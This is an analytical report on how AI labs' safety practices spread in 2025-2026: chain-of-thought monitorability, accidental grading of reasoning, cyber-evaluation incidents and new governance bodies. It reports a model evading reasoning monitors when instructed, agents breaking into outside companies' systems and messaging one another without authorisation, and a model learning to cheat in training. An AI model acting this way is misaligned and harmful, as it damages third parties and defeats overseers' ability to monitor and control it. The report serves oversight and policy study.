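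They warned about the danger of training on a model's reasoning, but did not ask labs to promise never to do it, because they thought that some training of this kind might make models safer and that a firm commitment could rule it out. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, came closer to a rule. It recommended that labs prefer, "all else equal", not to train reasoning to "look nice". It did not recommend making the reasoning public, which could tempt labs to tidy it up.

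### Which labs were already doing this?

OpenAI had adopted the practice well before the joint paper, so it can't have got the idea there. It had hidden o1-preview's reasoning from users in 2024 partly for this reason, and earlier in 2025 its researchers had published experiments on the danger, which Korbak and colleagues cite. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes the reasoning as a private space where the model can think freely without being punished.

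Anthropic is a more promising case. It let the training signal for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, depend partly on the model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* attributes this to unclear priorities about whether to avoid it. By 2026 Anthropic was describing similar exposure of newer models' reasoning to the training signal as a technical error, so it had apparently adopted the norm against this in the meantime.

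That timing is consistent with the paper having influenced Anthropic, but Anthropic could also have followed OpenAI's earlier work or responded to questions METR asked while reviewing its pilot report on sabotage. Five Anthropic researchers also co-wrote the paper, and they may have persuaded their colleagues in the ordinary course of their jobs.

Shah and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind, in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, give their team some of the credit for the field's norms. They have the impression that its work "meaningfully moved the field" away from the view that written reasoning is often unfaithful. They were well placed to see this shift, and Shah was a senior author of the joint paper. But they are judging their own influence, and outsiders can't infer from a change in researchers' beliefs how Google trains Gemini.

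The best evidence of influence concerns measurement. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) appeared three months after the joint paper and cites it in the opening sentence. It proposes two measures that are easy to compute, legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning is included), and provides a prompt for scoring both with any capable model.

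OpenAI built a larger set of tests. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors caught more misbehaviour when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. Bowen Baker and Jakub Pachocki worked on it and had both signed the joint paper, so OpenAI was doing what its own staff had recommended. They might well have built the tests without the joint paper, so it is hard to say how much the collaboration added.

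### Breaking the norm by accident

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since admitted that some of their graders saw reasoning they weren't supposed to see.

| Models | How much of the training was affected | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01 per cent of samples, concentrated near the end | Technical error |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8 per cent of episodes | A separate technical error |
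| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5 per cent of attempts at tasks | Accidental access by automated graders |

Redwood Research was more worried by the repetition than by either of Anthropic's errors alone. It estimated that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by reading a random sample of what the graders saw, and that a couple of weeks' work would have produced a fairly reliable way to prevent it. It guessed that the errors happened because many teams were building training tasks and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. However, Anthropic didn't rely much on written reasoning when arguing that these models were safe.

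In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect it automatically, scanned its past training, and found that it had made the same mistake. OpenAI showed Redwood its analysis before publishing it.

OpenAI argued that the damage was probably small, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant throughout the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed, saying the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern that the news would otherwise have caused.

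The remaining concern was about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in 1,000 of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be:

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

So only 15 in every million attempts would train the model not to reveal its goal. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) That would hardly change an average score, but in an enormous training run it could still amount to many attempts. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its runs, so outsiders can't work out how many. The reviewer put the chance that the training had made the models hide anything of this kind at perhaps 3 per cent.

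This small exchange shows influence more clearly than the joint paper does. Redwood criticised a draft, OpenAI changed it, and the reviewer says OpenAI added answers to all his most important questions. The criticism changed what OpenAI disclosed but not how it trained the models.

The admissions also suggest that both labs take the norm seriously, since a company has little reason to report breaking a rule it doesn't accept. OpenAI wrote the norm into its September 2026 training guidelines, but following it may not protect the reasoning from indirect pressure. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks that Claude reveals less in its reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that the accidents aren't the main cause. He guesses that Claude doesn't clearly separate its reasoning from its answers, so training on the answers shapes both.

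### When readable reasoning has a cost

OpenAI found in an earlier study that its models' reasoning was generally easy to understand and monitor. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The system card called the decline "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

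Researchers disagree about why Astra became harder to monitor. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a method called recurrent depth, in which part of the network runs several times before the model writes anything. This can make a model much cheaper to run, but it lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Tomek Korbak, who had warned about designs like this with colleagues and now works at OpenAI, has said that Astra became harder to monitor because it was more intelligent, not because its architecture changed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. If he is right, other labs will probably have the same problem as their models improve, even if they keep their graders away from the reasoning.

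OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because other tests suggested that it was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged about half as many cases of more serious misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol. But if those monitors relied on the models' reasoning, some of the improvement might not be real. For example, if they had caught 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40 per cent of Astra's, they would have flagged half as many cases for Astra even if the two models misbehaved equally often.

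OpenAI's record on persistence is mixed. It kept measuring monitorability and published an embarrassing result, as the joint paper recommended. It weighed that result against other evidence before releasing the model, which the paper allows. OpenAI says preserving monitorability is still "a core goal" and that it won't accept further decline "beyond a limit". But Gizmodo notes that the company didn't explain how it would define that limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra came to it.

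A lab loses little by following the norm against grading a model's reasoning, as long as the reasoning stays readable by default. It would lose much more by turning down a cheaper design, or holding back a better model, to keep the reasoning readable. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, discusses how to avoid a race to the bottom in which each lab gives up some readability because it expects its rivals to do the same.

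## What else changes labs' practices?

A lab may change its practices because something went wrong, because a law requires it to, or because its newest model could do more damage than the last one. All three happened in 2026, so changes with these causes could easily be mistaken for results of discussion between labs.

### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills.

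| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| From 11 July | OpenAI agents under test break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its own tests and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular, the company that built the tests in question |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents, the earliest from April |
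| 5 August | Meta confirms an incident |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes its own pauses and new safeguards |
| 18 September | Google confirms three break-ins from May |

Most of these cases involve Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm that runs cybersecurity tests for several labs. NPR (2026) reported that Irregular had set up the leaky test environments for both Anthropic and Meta, and Google's incidents also happened in Irregular's tests. Some press reports, such as ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), also link OpenAI's incident to Irregular. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the break-in happened during OpenAI's internal evaluations.

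There may have been other cases. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular's August report on the incidents gave no total, using words like "several" and "a handful" instead. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It found the incident while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR.

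### Did one lab's disclosure prompt the next?

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began its review in response to OpenAI's announcement. It started two days after the announcement and found all three incidents within another day. The review covered 141,006 test runs. Neither Anthropic nor the two victims it had reached had noticed the incidents before, so they might otherwise have stayed hidden for much longer.

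This is good evidence that one lab influenced another, but the influence came from a public statement about an accident and didn't require the two companies to discuss their alignment plans.

Meta and Google probably learned of their incidents through Irregular. Anthropic writes that Irregular didn't know about the fault in its test environment until Anthropic's review. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it told all the affected labs in late July. If both accounts are right, OpenAI's announcement indirectly led Meta and Google to find out about their own models, because the labs shared Irregular as a contractor.

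The press seems to have done more to make those two companies speak publicly. Fortune (2026) reports that the news site The Information broke the story about Meta, which then confirmed it. Google had known about its incidents since the end of July but decided it didn't need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them about seven weeks later, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Google did inform the three affected organisations and, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, also notified the authorities.

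Anthropic had publicly encouraged other labs to do similar reviews, but there is no sign that either company acted on this appeal. However, Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta's statement compared its incident to those at other companies. A company may find it easier to admit a failure after its rivals have admitted similar ones.

### What OpenAI changed

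OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from doing any research work in which they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. The two-week pause mentioned earlier applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI held back its largest run for longer to test its safeguards on smaller runs first. It quarantined the research model mainly responsible for the break-in, and now requires stronger isolation wherever models run untrusted code.

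OpenAI says it slowed down because of the incident and because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to hack well enough to reach the company's Critical threshold. The first halt seems to have been a response to the incident, because it came immediately afterwards, more than two weeks before OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have crossed the threshold. Astra's abilities explain some of the later rules. For example, OpenAI began to monitor Astra whenever it used tools, but required this for other strong models only in training and evaluation. The two-week pause could have been due to either reason or both.

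OpenAI had some warning before July. In late May, one of its teams saw agents sending one another unauthorised messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise how significant this behaviour was. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank IAPS, also cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its approach to training could lead to incidents like this one. OpenAI made its biggest changes only after the incident, even though, if those reports are right, people had warned it that something like it could happen.

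The August measures evidently hadn't settled the matter, because OpenAI paused again in September.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises) for several weeks. Most had restarted by the end of August. Before the incidents, Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It has now added a classifier that can block an escape attempt before it happens and alert a person.

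Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules. Testers should keep the model offline by default and check this before each evaluation. They should tell it explicitly what is off limits, monitor it throughout, and make sure the task has a solution. Because testers often work for several labs, they may carry these rules to Anthropic's competitors.

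The last rule fits a finding OpenAI had reported five days earlier. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 (about 22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that its agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Anthropic may have reached the same conclusion independently, but it based some of its new simulations partly on the Hugging Face incident and thanked OpenAI for publishing the details.

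Some of Anthropic's largest changes came before any of this. In February it undid three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to cheat. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month, because faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could fix them. Another reason was the accidental training on models' reasoning described earlier, so the norm against such training probably contributed to the freeze. That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves.

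An outsider comparing Anthropic in January and September could easily attribute all of these changes to the July incidents. But the company admits that its earlier work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers.

### What Meta and Google changed

Meta said it was investigating, but declined to tell NPR more about what its model had done. Google said it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures, according to Telecom Talk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. Google did not treat the incidents as misalignment, because Gemini had stopped on its own each time.

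Anthropic's experience suggests this conclusion isn't safe. In July, Anthropic also thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and pointed out that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real. Researchers later restarted that model from various points in the same transcript, and it usually carried on attacking. Anthropic now says the model may have stopped by luck, and blames the incidents partly on its models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Unless Google has run similar tests, it can't be confident that Gemini would stop again.

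### Did the labs use their agreement to share information?

All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry-funded nonprofit, so they already had a formal way to warn one another. Its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs were not among them.

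In March 2025 every member signed a voluntary agreement to share safety and security information, as Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in models or their safeguards, such as a new jailbreak.
- **Threats:** attempts by outsiders to gain access to models or manipulate them.
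- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking or acting autonomously.

In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared such information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that, in its own assessment, this had helped them improve their security.

There is no public evidence that the labs used the agreement during the summer's incidents. Anthropic credits OpenAI's public announcement, and Irregular says it contacted the labs itself. The Frontier Model Forum's news list has no item about the incidents. This is weak evidence that the agreement went unused, because members could have shared warnings privately.

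It is also unclear how much the agreement covers. A model that can break into real companies surely has a capability of concern, but an outside tester's badly configured environment doesn't fit easily into any of the three categories. The labs also couldn't have shared incidents they didn't know about. Google's happened in May, but Irregular didn't tell the company until the end of July.

In May, more than a year after its members signed an agreement to share information, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that do so. Legal worries may therefore have limited what the members told one another.

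### How laws turned frameworks into duties

Labs first wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, but some now have to publish them. For example, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on 28 May 2026, to satisfy both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The document serves as OpenAI's official safety framework in California and as the public summary of one in Europe.

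OpenAI (2026) says that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond the law in places. But under the new document, OpenAI must reassess the framework at least once a year and publish any important change within 30 days, with its reasons. At least every six months, it must decide whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also report certain serious incidents to the authorities by legal deadlines.

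To meet these rules, OpenAI treats loss of control as one of four serious risks, alongside hacking, weapons such as biological ones, and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This includes a model evading its developer's or user's controls, or doing something on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI counts harm as severe if, for example, one incident kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

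The framework sorts models into three tiers for this risk:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete complex tasks, though not as well as an expert; deceive people only in narrow tests that prompt it to |
| 2 | Match an expert on long projects; reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its chain of thought |
| 3 | Beat the best experts on most complex projects and work alone for long periods; hide so well that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control |

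This is a real change for OpenAI, which in 2025 had treated most behaviours of this kind only as subjects for research.

OpenAI still has plenty of discretion. It calls most of these tiers "exploratory", decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and only sometimes applies the process to internal use. In its own tests, Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, but a model reaches the second tier only if it can do so "reliably", and OpenAI decides what counts as reliable. Judging by OpenAI's account, the laws require a company to publish and maintain a process for dealing with loss of control, but don't set a standard of alignment its models must meet.

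IAPS notes that no US federal rule requires companies to report internal models or incidents. After the break-ins, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter calling for federal testing standards and a duty to disclose. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records. This pressure may have affected how much OpenAI revealed, but it can't explain the decision to publish a technical report, because OpenAI (2026) had already promised one when it first disclosed its role.

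### Ranking the causes

| Practice | Main cause | Second cause | How sure can we be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stricter isolation and monitoring of evaluations | Its own incidents | OpenAI's disclosure | Very sure of both |
| OpenAI's training pause in August | The Hugging Face incident | Astra's hacking ability | Very sure that both mattered, less sure of the order |
| OpenAI's published rules on loss of control | Laws in California and the EU | METR's idea of a safety framework | Very sure about the laws, fairly sure about METR |

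What Anthropic found in its search probably changed its practices more than OpenAI's disclosure did, although Anthropic wouldn't have started looking without the disclosure. If the search had found nothing, Anthropic would probably have restarted its evaluations with far fewer changes. The dates support the company's account, although it has an interest in seeming quick to respond.

OpenAI doesn't attribute its August pause to other labs. Other labs' views might have affected how long it lasted, but there is no evidence that they did. Treating the incident as a bigger cause than other labs' views is a judgement based on how quickly OpenAI stopped work afterwards.

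The rules on loss of control came out in May, so the summer's incidents can't have caused them. OpenAI says it wrote the document to explain how it meets its legal obligations. Without those obligations, it might still have added rules on loss of control eventually, as Google DeepMind had already done, but probably not in this form.

OpenAI also writes that its approach "draws on the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies first introduced by METR". The evidence on how frameworks spread in 2023 lacked this kind of acknowledgement, though OpenAI credits METR and not Anthropic. Discussion may also have influenced OpenAI through the laws, since legislators were requiring a kind of document that METR and the labs had already invented.

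## What are the companies now trying to agree on?

In 2026 the leading labs began to discuss several agreements, mostly about how to test models, report accidents and control the pace of development. Researchers can share a finding without committing their employers to anything, but these agreements are harder to reach because executives have to accept limits on what they build or when they release it.

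### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The oldest such promise is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that a race in the last stages of building AGI would leave no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

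This assist clause is an unusually strong form of coordination, because OpenAI would stop competing if a rival got far enough ahead. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions are met. Suppose the makers of Heron think they have a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within 18 months. OpenAI could keep competing by replying that the estimate is too high, that OpenAI is itself closer to AGI, or that Heron's makers don't care enough about safety.

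OpenAI doesn't appear to have ever invoked the clause, and its present status is unclear. OpenAI's head of global affairs didn't mention it when he described how the company wanted to work with other labs (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He wrote that OpenAI would help build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support", and he wanted governments to set shared safety thresholds for when development should slow or stop. The companies would still compete under this approach, but they would follow common rules.

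### Hassabis's proposal and the working groups

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body to test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his view that most of the money would probably have to come from the industry, because the body would need top specialists and enough computing power for large tests.

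Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American brokers under the supervision of a government agency. It can fine its members or bar them from the industry. The law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join, so a broker can't escape the rules by leaving.

According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), working groups from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had met several times since July, most recently in the week before 14 September. OpenAI confirmed the talks the next day. Its spokesperson said they had been under way since Hassabis's proposal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.

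The three companies first wanted the government to be involved. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more. The Information got this account from unnamed sources, and 李 summarises it in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. If the account is right, the labs are regulating themselves partly because the government asked them to go first.

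### The argument over pace

A standards body could make every lab run the same tests without slowing any of them down. Employees of AI companies addressed the labs' speed in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which can show executives what their staff want but can't bind their companies.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he proposed three steps:

1. Labs let independent evaluators work inside them.
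2. Labs coordinate on how fast they improve their most advanced models.
3. Governments and companies cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in regardless of what its competitors did. It couldn't make the same commitment on the other two steps, which depend on rivals and foreign governments.

Sam Altman replied that he agreed with Amodei about pace, which he called a primary topic of OpenAI's discussions in recent weeks. He said OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Hassabis thought that Amodei was pointing in the right direction but that "the details need working through". Elon Musk also supported Amodei. Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

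Only Altman's reply included a specific promise, and it was about evaluators. Executives can easily agree that the industry should pace itself while disagreeing about what this means. Even Anthropic's 14-day wait, described earlier, is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommended. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI still hadn't announced a joint limit on pace.

### How the Standards Authority would work

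In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch their standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. One news aggregator has since said that the authority has launched, but this is unconfirmed without an announcement from the companies or the authority.

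The authority would write standards for testing models before release, for reporting safety and security incidents, and for certifying auditors. It would also spell out how labs should carry out promises they have already made voluntarily. For Heron, the process might look like this:

1. Heron scores above a certain level on the authority's benchmarks, so it counts as a frontier model and needs an evaluation.
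2. Before Heron's release, an outside tester examines it according to the common standard.
3. A certified auditor checks whether Heron's makers have kept the promises in their own safety framework.
4. If Heron later breaks into another company's systems, its makers report this in the same way that any other lab would.

Nobody has explained publicly what would happen if Heron failed the evaluation. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies have not set out the authority's enforcement powers. FINRA gets its power from the law, and three companies can't give themselves the same power over a fourth that doesn't want to join.

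The working group also hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this work. Some members of the group doubted that the centre had the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted to add tests of their own. If the two bodies ran similar tests and got different results, a lab could point to the result it preferred, unless someone had decided in advance which one counted.

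Membership was also unsettled. As of September, the group did not expect to include Meta or the many developers of open models (which anyone can download) in the first round of evaluations. They might come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The three founders would therefore write the rules before some of the companies that might have to follow them had joined, which is one reason for the complaint that the plan would favour incumbents.

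All three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which also works on safety standards. The new authority is supposed to have more power to get its standards implemented and might be directly involved in testing, but so far this difference is mostly an intention. Someone who had worked with the forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

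The working group had also discussed possible leaders for the authority, including Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano were candidates for scientific adviser. Both know the subject well, but METR evaluates the labs and might need the authority's certification, and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. 李 reports that the group hadn't yet approached some of the people on its list.

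### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It brought in Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed new rules. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- It should monitor its models' capabilities during training and deployment.
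- An internal team should have the power to verify that the controls work.
- An independent external auditor should examine them.
- A committee of the board should oversee the whole process.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, counts 308 words in it and finds no deadlines, no named auditors and no consequences for a company that ignores it. The commentary also claims that every signatory already had all four layers. That is probably too harsh, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found no independent audit of Google DeepMind's safety framework. But the accord was weaker than what Anthropic and OpenAI had been publicly asking for that month. Lehane, for example, had called for mandatory federal requirements.

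The signatories have since filled one of these gaps. On 3 December they met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which CNA lists:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced how it will introduce internal controls, including some on the alignment of its models |
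| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review whether it is complying |

The accord is still nonbinding, as Semafor noted (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meetings on time. But a company that hasn't hired an auditor by January will have missed a public deadline, which is easier to notice than a failure to follow a general principle.

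The first deadline may also come before the Standards Authority exists. If so, the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has set a common standard for who is qualified. In September OpenAI endorsed two California bills that would address part of this problem, one on approving independent assessors and the other on registering AI auditors. Both were then waiting for the governor's signature.

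The December goals mention alignment, but in a narrow sense. The companies are to monitor the alignment of their models in critical areas so that the models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways". This describes the summer's break-ins well, but it would not obviously cover Heron falsifying a safety test on a computer it had permission to use, which is also misalignment and might do more damage in the long run.

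### The Paris call

In November the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", along with ten AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. Cohere signed even though its chief executive had accused the big American labs in September of using safety as an excuse to form a "cartel". It may be more willing to accept common rules when several governments and smaller developers help make them.

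According to BetaKit, the companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warning of problems, and shut systems down when something goes wrong. The signatories also agreed to disclose what frontier models can do and what risks they pose, and to develop and follow common technical standards.

The promise to shut systems down goes further than anything in the White House accord. How much further depends on who decides whether something has gone wrong and how serious it is. OpenAI paused its own work several times in 2026, so it could say it already keeps this promise. It is also unclear how the promise would be enforced.

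The American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris call, which remains open to others. Of the companies already named, only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed both the call and the White House accord. Google and Meta have signed only the accord, while Mistral and Cohere have signed only the call. A lab can therefore support "international standards" and "voluntary controls" without accepting the same obligations as its closest competitor.

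### Evaluators inside the labs

Of Amodei's three steps, companies have made the most progress on letting in evaluators. Outside testers used to examine a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research (2026) argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. Suppose Heron learns to cheat in March, and by June its makers have trained it to stop. A tester who first sees Heron in June may find nothing wrong. An evaluator who was there in March would know about the cheating and could ask whether the training had removed it or taught Heron to hide it.

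Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a six-person team from METR. The team has desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

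The team can't normally see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. To reduce this risk, METR keeps the team's work separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR now has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unusually well placed to notice a weakness that the two companies share, but the separation probably makes that harder.

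Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly disagree with them without revealing what they cover. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. Redactions matter a great deal in practice, as those in METR's November assessment showed.

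Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

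### What OpenAI agreed to

In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- **Apollo Research** will investigate whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training. It will publish what it finds, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
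- **METR** will carry out two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.

This is closer to the central problem of alignment than anything else the companies have agreed to in 2026. Apollo's team of six, for example, will spend four months studying whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, and whether anyone could spot the reasoning behind such behavior. OpenAI says evaluators can see model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

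The access is still narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule might well deter employees with serious complaints from speaking up.

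OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can get official statements about things they have learned informally. It also pointed out that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and said it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo argued in September that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's, but in November it accepted "scoped rules of access" and called the arrangement *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). However, it secured the right to explain publicly what conditions OpenAI had placed on its work, so readers of its reports will be able to tell whether Apollo found no problem after a thorough search or wasn't allowed to look.

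OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme may well meet the accord's requirement but doesn't meet Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement didn't mention. He is still glad that OpenAI chose good evaluators without being forced to. His distinction seems right. The accord requires only independent assessment, so a company can honour it while giving evaluators much less than Altman offered.

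### What is binding, and what concerns alignment?

| Item | Does it bind anyone? | What is it about? |
|---|---|---|
| Assist clause | OpenAI promised to follow it, but also judges when it applies | Ending a race to AGI |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | No | Pace |
| Amodei's three steps | No, though Anthropic has acted on the first | Outside checking, pace and global cooperation |
| Standards Authority | Not yet; its members and powers are undecided | Testing, incident reports and auditors |
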